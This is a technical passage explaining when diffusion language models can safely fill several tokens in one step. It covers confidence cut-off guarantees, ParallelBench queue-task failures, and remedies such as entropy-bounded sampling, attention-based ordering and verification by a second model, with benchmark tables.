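Always taking the top candidate in each blank avoids random mismatches, but it can still produce an unlikely combination. Suppose the probabilities for two blanks are 0.34 for "South Dakota", 0.34 for "North Carolina" and 0.32 for "South Carolina". The top candidates are "South" for the first blank and "Carolina" for the second, with 0.66 each, so the software writes "South Carolina", the least likely of the three names.

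High enough confidence rules this out. Suppose the top candidate in each of *n* blanks has a probability above 1 − ε. The lower bound for unknown dependence, from the section on combining scores, then gives

$$P(\text{all top candidates}) > 1 - n\varepsilon$$

Any other combination has a different token in at least one blank. The combination cannot be more probable than that token is in that blank, so its probability is below ε. The top candidates together are therefore the most probable combination whenever 1 − *n*ε is at least ε, which means

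$$(n+1)\,\varepsilon \le 1$$

This matches the condition in Wu and colleagues' theorem. They also prove that no weaker condition on ε would be enough. For two blanks, the limit is a confidence of 2/3. The Carolina example fails with a confidence of 0.66, just below this limit.

| Every score is above | Blanks that are safe to fill together |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 9 |
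| 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.97 | 32 |

Wu and colleagues' software fills every blank whose top candidate reaches a cut-off, or the single most confident blank if none does. The default cut-off is 0.9, with blocks of 32 tokens. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same settings to test their method, and *Flash-dLLM* (2026) keeps the cut-off but uses blocks of 16. A cut-off of 0.9 guarantees the result for only nine blanks, but a single step could fill all 32. The guarantee may still hold for more than nine, since many scores are well above the cut-off.

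In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, LLaDA solved a short arithmetic problem correctly in 20 runs of the model with a cut-off of 0.9, and in 9 runs with a cut-off of 0.7. At 0.7, where the guarantee covers only two blanks, the answer contained the phrase "it takes takes".

### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem identifies the most probable combination, but it doesn't guarantee that words drawn at random will fit together. If "New York" has a probability of 0.9 and "Los Angeles" 0.1, taking the most probable word for each blank gives "New York", but drawing each word separately at random gives a mismatched pair 18% of the time. Wu and colleagues also show that drawing *n* words separately changes the probability of any outcome by at most (3*n* − 1)ε/2. With ε at 0.1, this limit is 0.25 for two blanks but 1.3 for nine, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more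 than 1.

The proof also assumes that the probabilities for the separate blanks all come from one consistent distribution over combinations of words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that real models may satisfy this only approximately. The guarantee applies to one step at a time, so a series of steps that each meet it may not produce the most probable text overall.

The theorem also does not address whether the words are true. If a model gives "Haydn" and "1732" a probability of 0.95 each, filling both blanks at once is safe in the theorem's sense, even if Mozart wrote the symphony.

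### Speed and accuracy with a cut-off

On common tests, a cut-off of 0.9 reduces accuracy only slightly. The table gives Wu and colleagues' results for LLaDA with answers of up to 256 tokens.

| Test | Accuracy, standard method | Accuracy, cut-off of 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.5× |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 33.5% | 33.4% | 2.7× |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | 41.5% | 43.9% | 3.3× |
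| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 29.4% | 28.4% | 4.1× |

A cache that reuses earlier computation raised the speed-up on school maths to 8.1×, at 78.5% accuracy. The largest speed-up in the paper, 27.6×, came from combining a cache with the cut-off on answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and accuracy fell from 77.3% to 76.0%.

Wu and colleagues' second rule, unlike a fixed cut-off, depends on how many blanks the software is about to fill. It ranks the blanks from highest to lowest confidence and fills the first *n*, where *n* is the largest number for which (*n* + 1)(1 − *c*ₙ) is below a chosen limit and *c*ₙ is the lowest confidence among those *n*. A limit of 1 corresponds to the theorem. On school maths, with a cache used for both, this rule was about 1.4 times as fast as the fixed cut-off (78.5 tokens per second against 54.4), but accuracy fell from 78.5% to 77.5%.

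Kasa, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-dLLM++*, point out that this rule treats every blank as if it were as doubtful as the worst one. Their version uses all the scores and fills *n* blanks if

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - (n-1) > 1 - c_n$$

Suppose four blanks have confidence scores of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.75. The earlier rule with a limit of 1 rejects the group, because 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, which is over the limit. The new rule accepts it, because 3.72 − 3 = 0.72, which is greater than 0.25. Both rules give the same guarantee. With the new rule, throughput on LLaDA was up to 37% higher at comparable accuracy.

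### Losses by type of task

Much of the damage may not show up in maths and programming tests. Kang and colleagues built ParallelBench from 17 tasks that are easy for people but differ in how strongly the output tokens depend on one another. Ten involve a queue of customers.

Copying the queue involves no dependence, because the prompt determines every name. Replacing one randomly chosen person involves a limited amount, at most 1.44 bits however long the queue. Shuffling the queue involves an amount that grows without limit, since no name may appear twice. Kang and colleagues derive the chance that an ideal model produces a valid shuffle when the software fills a fixed number of places per step. Their formula gives these values:

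| Names in the queue | One per step | Two per step | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 37.5% | 9.4% |
| 6 | 100% | 31.3% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 100% | 24.6% | 0.04% |

A cut-off above 0.5 solves the shuffling problem. While two or more places are empty, no name has a probability above 0.5, so none reaches the cut-off and the software fills one place at a time.

The same cut-off can fail when the task is to replace one random person in a queue. In a queue of 20, each place should keep its original name with probability 0.95. This is above the cut-off of 0.9, so the software fills all 20 places at once with the original names and replaces nobody. That output should never occur, even though each token has a high confidence score. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because 21 × 0.05 = 1.05, which is just over the limit of 1.

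In tests on queues of three to six people, LLaDA 1.5 copied the queue almost perfectly however many tokens it wrote per step. It was also nearly perfect at replacing a random person and at shuffling the queue when it wrote one token per step, but its accuracy on both tasks dropped quickly as it wrote more tokens per step, fastest for shuffling. When it had to replace the person at a stated position, it was right less than half the time even at one token per step, but its accuracy hardly fell as it wrote more.

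The next table compares two diffusion models, writing two tokens per step, with an ordinary language model. The queues have 15 people.

| Task and measure | LLaDA 1.5 | Dream 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, one token at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the queue, correct | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse the queue, correct | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Shuffle the queue, correct | 18% | 87% | 96% |
| Replace a random person, correct | 70% | 99% | 88% |
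| Paraphrase a sentence, grammatical | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| Write a sentence from four unrelated words, grammatical | 72% | 56% | 99% |

These are different models, so writing in parallel does not explain every gap. Dream's results also show that writing two tokens per step need not greatly reduce accuracy on a task with dependent tokens. Training LLaDA 1.5 on each queue task separately gives better evidence. After this training, its accuracy at one token per step rose to nearly 100% on every task. With more tokens per step, accuracy stayed high for replacing a person at a stated position but still fell for random replacement and shuffling, and lack of skill cannot explain those losses.

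The mistakes resemble the "New Angeles" example. Asked to shuffle a queue that included Jessica Martin and Tyler Lopez, LLaDA 1.5 wrote "Jessica Lopez" and "Tyler Martin". Other outputs contained "drinks drinks" and "an disrespectful student". Similarity in wording or meaning changed much less than grammar did, so a test that relies on similarity can miss such errors.

No single cut-off suited all the tasks. Kang and colleagues also worked out how the software would perform if the best cut-off for each example were known in advance. It would have the highest accuracy and be much faster than with fixed cut-offs of similar accuracy.

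### Choosing which blanks to fill

One remedy limits how much dependence a step can ignore. The entropy-bounded sampler, which Ben-Hamu and colleagues published in 2025, fills the largest group of blanks whose combined entropy stays within a limit. *Roll Out and Roll Back* (2026) describes it as a drop-in replacement for ordinary samplers, and Kang and colleagues cite a speed-up of two to three times. It works because a combination has at least as much entropy as its most uncertain blank, so

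$$C \le \sum_i H(y_i) - \max_i H(y_i)$$

Nearly certain blanks have little entropy and so cannot depend on one another much. In the "New York" example the right-hand side is 1 bit, which is the true value. In other cases it can be far above the true value, because two uncertain blanks may be independent.

*DOS* (Zhou, Hu and Huang, 2026) uses attention to decide which blanks to fill first. For each blank, the method adds up the attention weights on the prompt and the text already written, averaged over the heads of one layer. It fills the blanks whose totals are highest, on the assumption that the existing text determines them best. The chosen blanks may still depend on one another, as the two blanks in "New York" could even if both attend strongly to the prompt. Zhou and colleagues therefore also combine DOS with the entropy limit.

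The table gives their results for LLaDA on school maths, with the whole 512-token answer as a single block.

| Order of filling | Blanks per step | Accuracy | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | One | 31.7% | 512 |
| Highest confidence | All above a cut-off | 33.1% | 195 |
| Highest confidence | Entropy limit | 32.2% | 300 |
| DOS | One | 84.3% | 512 |
| DOS | Entropy limit | 84.6% | 163 |

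The difference of about 50 points must come from the order in which blanks are filled rather than from filling several together, because filling by confidence did just as badly at one blank per step. With blocks of 32 tokens, a common practice that forces the model to work roughly from left to right, the competing methods reached 82.6–83.4%. DOS beats them by about one point in that setting.

DOS lost almost no accuracy when it filled several blanks per step. Across two maths and two programming tests, LLaDA needed only 30–48% as many runs with the entropy limit as without it, and its accuracy changed by between −0.6 and +2.4 points. But parallel writing does relatively little harm on these kinds of test. Zhou and colleagues did not test open-ended writing, and they acknowledge that attention need not match the real dependence between tokens.

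### Checking the combination

Another remedy is to check whether the proposed tokens fit together. An ordinary language model can do this in one run, because every token already has a complete prefix. It would give "Angeles" a probability near zero after "New", so the product of its scores would reveal the mismatch. This requires a second model, which may have learned less than the first.

Adaptive parallel decoding, or APD (Israel and colleagues, 2025), uses a small ordinary language model in this way. In Kang and colleagues' tests on Dream 7B, APD did better than a fixed cut-off when the model wrote many tokens per step, but worse when it wrote few. Wu and colleagues chose a cut-off partly because an extra model makes a system more complicated.

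The diffusion model can also check each word it has written against the words on both sides once they are in place. WINO, which Hong and colleagues published in 2025, can take back tokens it has already written. On ParallelBench, it balanced speed and quality better than a fixed cut-off, but did far worse than the hypothetical system with the best cut-off for each example. Two other methods that turn doubtful tokens back into blanks did not significantly improve results on the queue tasks.

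Knowing how strongly the blanks depend on one another would allow a model to fill more of them at once. Kasa and colleagues prove that the top candidates remain the most probable combination if *C*, measured with natural logarithms, is below Δ²/2. Δ is the gap between the products of the separate probabilities for the best combination and the runner-up. Five blanks with scores of 0.8 fail the ordinary guarantee, but filling them together would be safe if *C* were below about 0.03. The researchers' software doesn't use this result because *C* cannot be calculated from the separate probabilities.

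The same problem arises when ordinary language models predict several tokens ahead. Medusa gives such a model small extra components that guess the next few tokens, and the model normally checks the guesses before keeping them. When Kang and colleagues switched off the check and made the model write two tokens per step instead of one, quality dropped significantly, even when the task was to copy a list.
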